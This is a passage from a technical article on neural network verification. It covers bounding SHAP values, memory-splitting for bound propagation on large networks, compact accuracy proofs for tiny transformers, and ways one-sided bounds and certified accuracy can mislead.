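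In the running example, take the input (1, 1) and the background (0, 0). The output is 0 with neither feature, 2 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone and 2 with both. Adding x1 raises the output by 2 when x2 is absent and by 1 when it is present, so the SHAP value of x1 is the average, 1.5. Adding x2 raises the output by 1 when x1 is absent and by 0 when it is present, so its SHAP value is 0.5.

Boetius and colleagues bound these values without listing every set. They replace the choice of whether to include a feature with a number m between 0 and 1, and run bound propagation over that range. The contribution of x1 is then

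s(1, m) − s(0, m) = 2 − m,

which lies between 1 and 2. The contribution of x2 is 1 − m, which lies between 0 and 1. The bounds already prove that x1 matters at least as much as x2. If a user needs exact values, the method splits the sets into those with and without a chosen feature, bounds each group and adds the results according to their weights. In this example one split is enough for each value.

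Here the method computes both a lower and an upper bound, so the user can see how much uncertainty is left and stop when it no longer matters. If the interval is wide, the user can fall back on an ordinary estimate but should label it as one.

Boetius and colleagues compared their implementation, VeriSHAP, with an optimised program that lists every set. The optimised program was faster for up to about a million sets, but ran out of graphics memory beyond that. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 2^25 sets, or about 34 million. On a dataset with 2^60 sets, it took 13 seconds to bound every value to within 10 per cent of the network's output. It also computed exact values in 34 seconds for an MNIST image divided into 64 blocks, because the output was constant over many of the 2^64 sets.

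The number of features doesn't determine the difficulty, though. VeriSHAP found no tight bounds on three datasets with fewer than 60 features. A single estimate is also much faster than VeriSHAP, but it comes with no indication of its error. On one dataset, running a popular estimator 100 times to measure its spread took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP found the exact values in 25 seconds.

These proofs concern the value of a formula. They don't show that the formula gives a good explanation, and the answer changes with the choice of background data.

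### Large networks

Bound propagation has to store the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds, which can take more memory than a single GPU has. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of splitting this data between two GPUs.

The largest network Vorobyov and Ilyushin handled has 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs and one output, which makes more than a billion weights. The property was robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations with ε = 0.01. Dividing both the weights and the coefficients reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But they report only memory use for this network, not how tight the bounds were or whether they proved anything, so the result shows only that the computation fits in memory.

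This method uses IBP for some of the hidden neurons' intervals to avoid sending data back and forth. In tests on smaller MNIST networks with ε = 0.02, its lower bounds fell below those of ordinary CROWN on one processor, which is reason for caution. The table shows the size of the gap.

| Network | Largest loss in the lower bound |
|---|---|
| 256×2 | 0.00000006 |
| 256×4 | 5.64 |
| 256×6 | 792 |

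All the bounds remained sound, but a loss of 792 would make them useless for most purposes. The billion-weight network avoids this problem because it has only one hidden layer, so its size is little evidence of how the bounds would perform on deep networks.

The other method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the computation reaches it. Its bounds were bit-for-bit identical to the originals, and it saved 34 to 39 per cent of peak memory on wide networks. The verifier used it to prove a property of a CIFAR-100 image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights, without splitting. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give neither the perturbation size nor the bound for that proof, and dividing the weights saved no memory on that network. In a full branch-and-bound run, the slopes that α-CROWN optimises take up most of the memory. For the 256×6 network they needed about 1.5 gigabytes,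 a thousand times as much as the weights.

The competition's classifier with 138 million parameters is therefore better evidence of what verifiers can prove about large trained networks.

### Language models

For transformers, the architecture behind language models, the most complete proofs concern very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has 8,320 weights, calculated from the stated dimensions. The one-sided bound is a number that a model's average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs can't fall below.

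Running a model on every input gives its exact accuracy. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do the task. Each model pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to. Their second proof uses this structure to check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It then derives a bound for all inputs from these checks. Even shorter proofs use more details of the mechanism.

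| Proof | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| At most three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| More of the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third guarantees a much lower accuracy, because the explanation of the mechanism is incomplete and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. These worst-case errors add up across the parts of the model, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Some proofs as short as the third guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent.

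Later work has extended the method to slightly harder tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained useful bounds for models that do modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) and other group operations. The main obstacle to extending the method to larger models, according to the same paper, is that researchers must write each proof by hand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the proofs mainly as a way to test explanations of a model's mechanism, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

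Other researchers prove statements about parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the attention weights inside a transformer over a set of perturbed inputs, which makes it possible to certify, for example, that the same few words keep receiving the most attention. Another approach uses neural network verifiers to find a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole over a region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this approach and the accuracy proofs still work only on small models.

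None of these works proves a safety property of a large language model in use. The model's size is one obstacle, and stating the property formally is another. Gross and colleagues could define the right answer for every input, and robustness proofs need a perturbation set and a margin. It is unclear how to express "never gives dangerous instructions" in either form. For now, a verifier would return "unknown" for nearly every such property, so safety would depend entirely on the fallback.

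### Where the rule does not help

A one-sided bound can't show that a system is unsafe. CORA returned "unknown" for one of the two double-pendulum controllers in the 2026 competition, but CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that controller safe. Someone who read CORA's answer as a warning would have rejected a controller that meets its specification. The other controller violates its specification, and the tools showed this by simulating a run that leaves the safe region. Simulations have numerical errors, so CORA encloses the run in a computed set before it reports a violation.

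Nor does certified accuracy reliably show which of two networks is more robust. Consider 1,000 test images and two networks that classify all of them correctly. Around every image, the score of the only rival class depends on the perturbation as follows, with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1:

- Network A: s(x) from the running example, which is at most 2.
- Network B: 3·ReLU(x1), which is at most 3.

In both networks, the correct class has a constant score of 2.5 on 400 images, 3.5 on another 400 and 4.5 on the remaining 200. Network A's rival score has the same upper bounds as in the running example: 4 with IBP, 3 with the triangle relaxation and 2 with branch and bound. A is therefore robust on all 1,000 images. For network B, all three methods give the exact value of 3, so B is robust only on the 600 images where the correct class scores 3.5 or 4.5.

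| Verifier | Certified accuracy of A | Certified accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 20% | 60% |
| Triangle relaxation | 60% | 60% |
| Branch and bound | 100% | 60% |

IBP ranks the networks in the wrong order, and the triangle relaxation can't distinguish them. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so we can conclude that A is more robust than B only if A's certified accuracy exceeds B's accuracy under attack. Branch and bound certifies enough of A's inputs to meet this condition, since an attack that tries x1 = 1 lowers B's accuracy to 60 per cent.

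Certified accuracy does measure something useful for the factory with an inspector. If its verifier uses IBP, network B really does save more inspections.

The way a user describes the perturbation can also change how many cases a verifier certifies. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the worst error of a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. An error in estimating the channel rotates all the received symbols by the same angle. If the verifier gives each symbol its own interval, it also allows combinations that no single rotation can produce. With the same training method and errors of up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified 19 cases using separate intervals and 192 using two shared coordinates to describe the rotation.

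A proof also doesn't cover inputs outside its perturbation set. In the running example, the output stays below 2.5 over the whole box, but at (1.3, 0), just outside, it is 2.6. A proof for one set also holds for any smaller set inside it, so a user who is unsure how large the perturbations will be should ask about the larger set, though this may produce more "unknown" answers.

For a controller, the assumptions also include the time horizon and the model of the physics. Two benchmarks with a swinging weight on a cart require the system to reach a goal region within five seconds. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved this in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues found that both specifications fail when the physics advances in half-second steps. The result for the single-pendulum benchmark depends on how often the controller acts. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the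 specification for a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds, while immrax found a run that violates it under the assumption that the controller reacts continuously.
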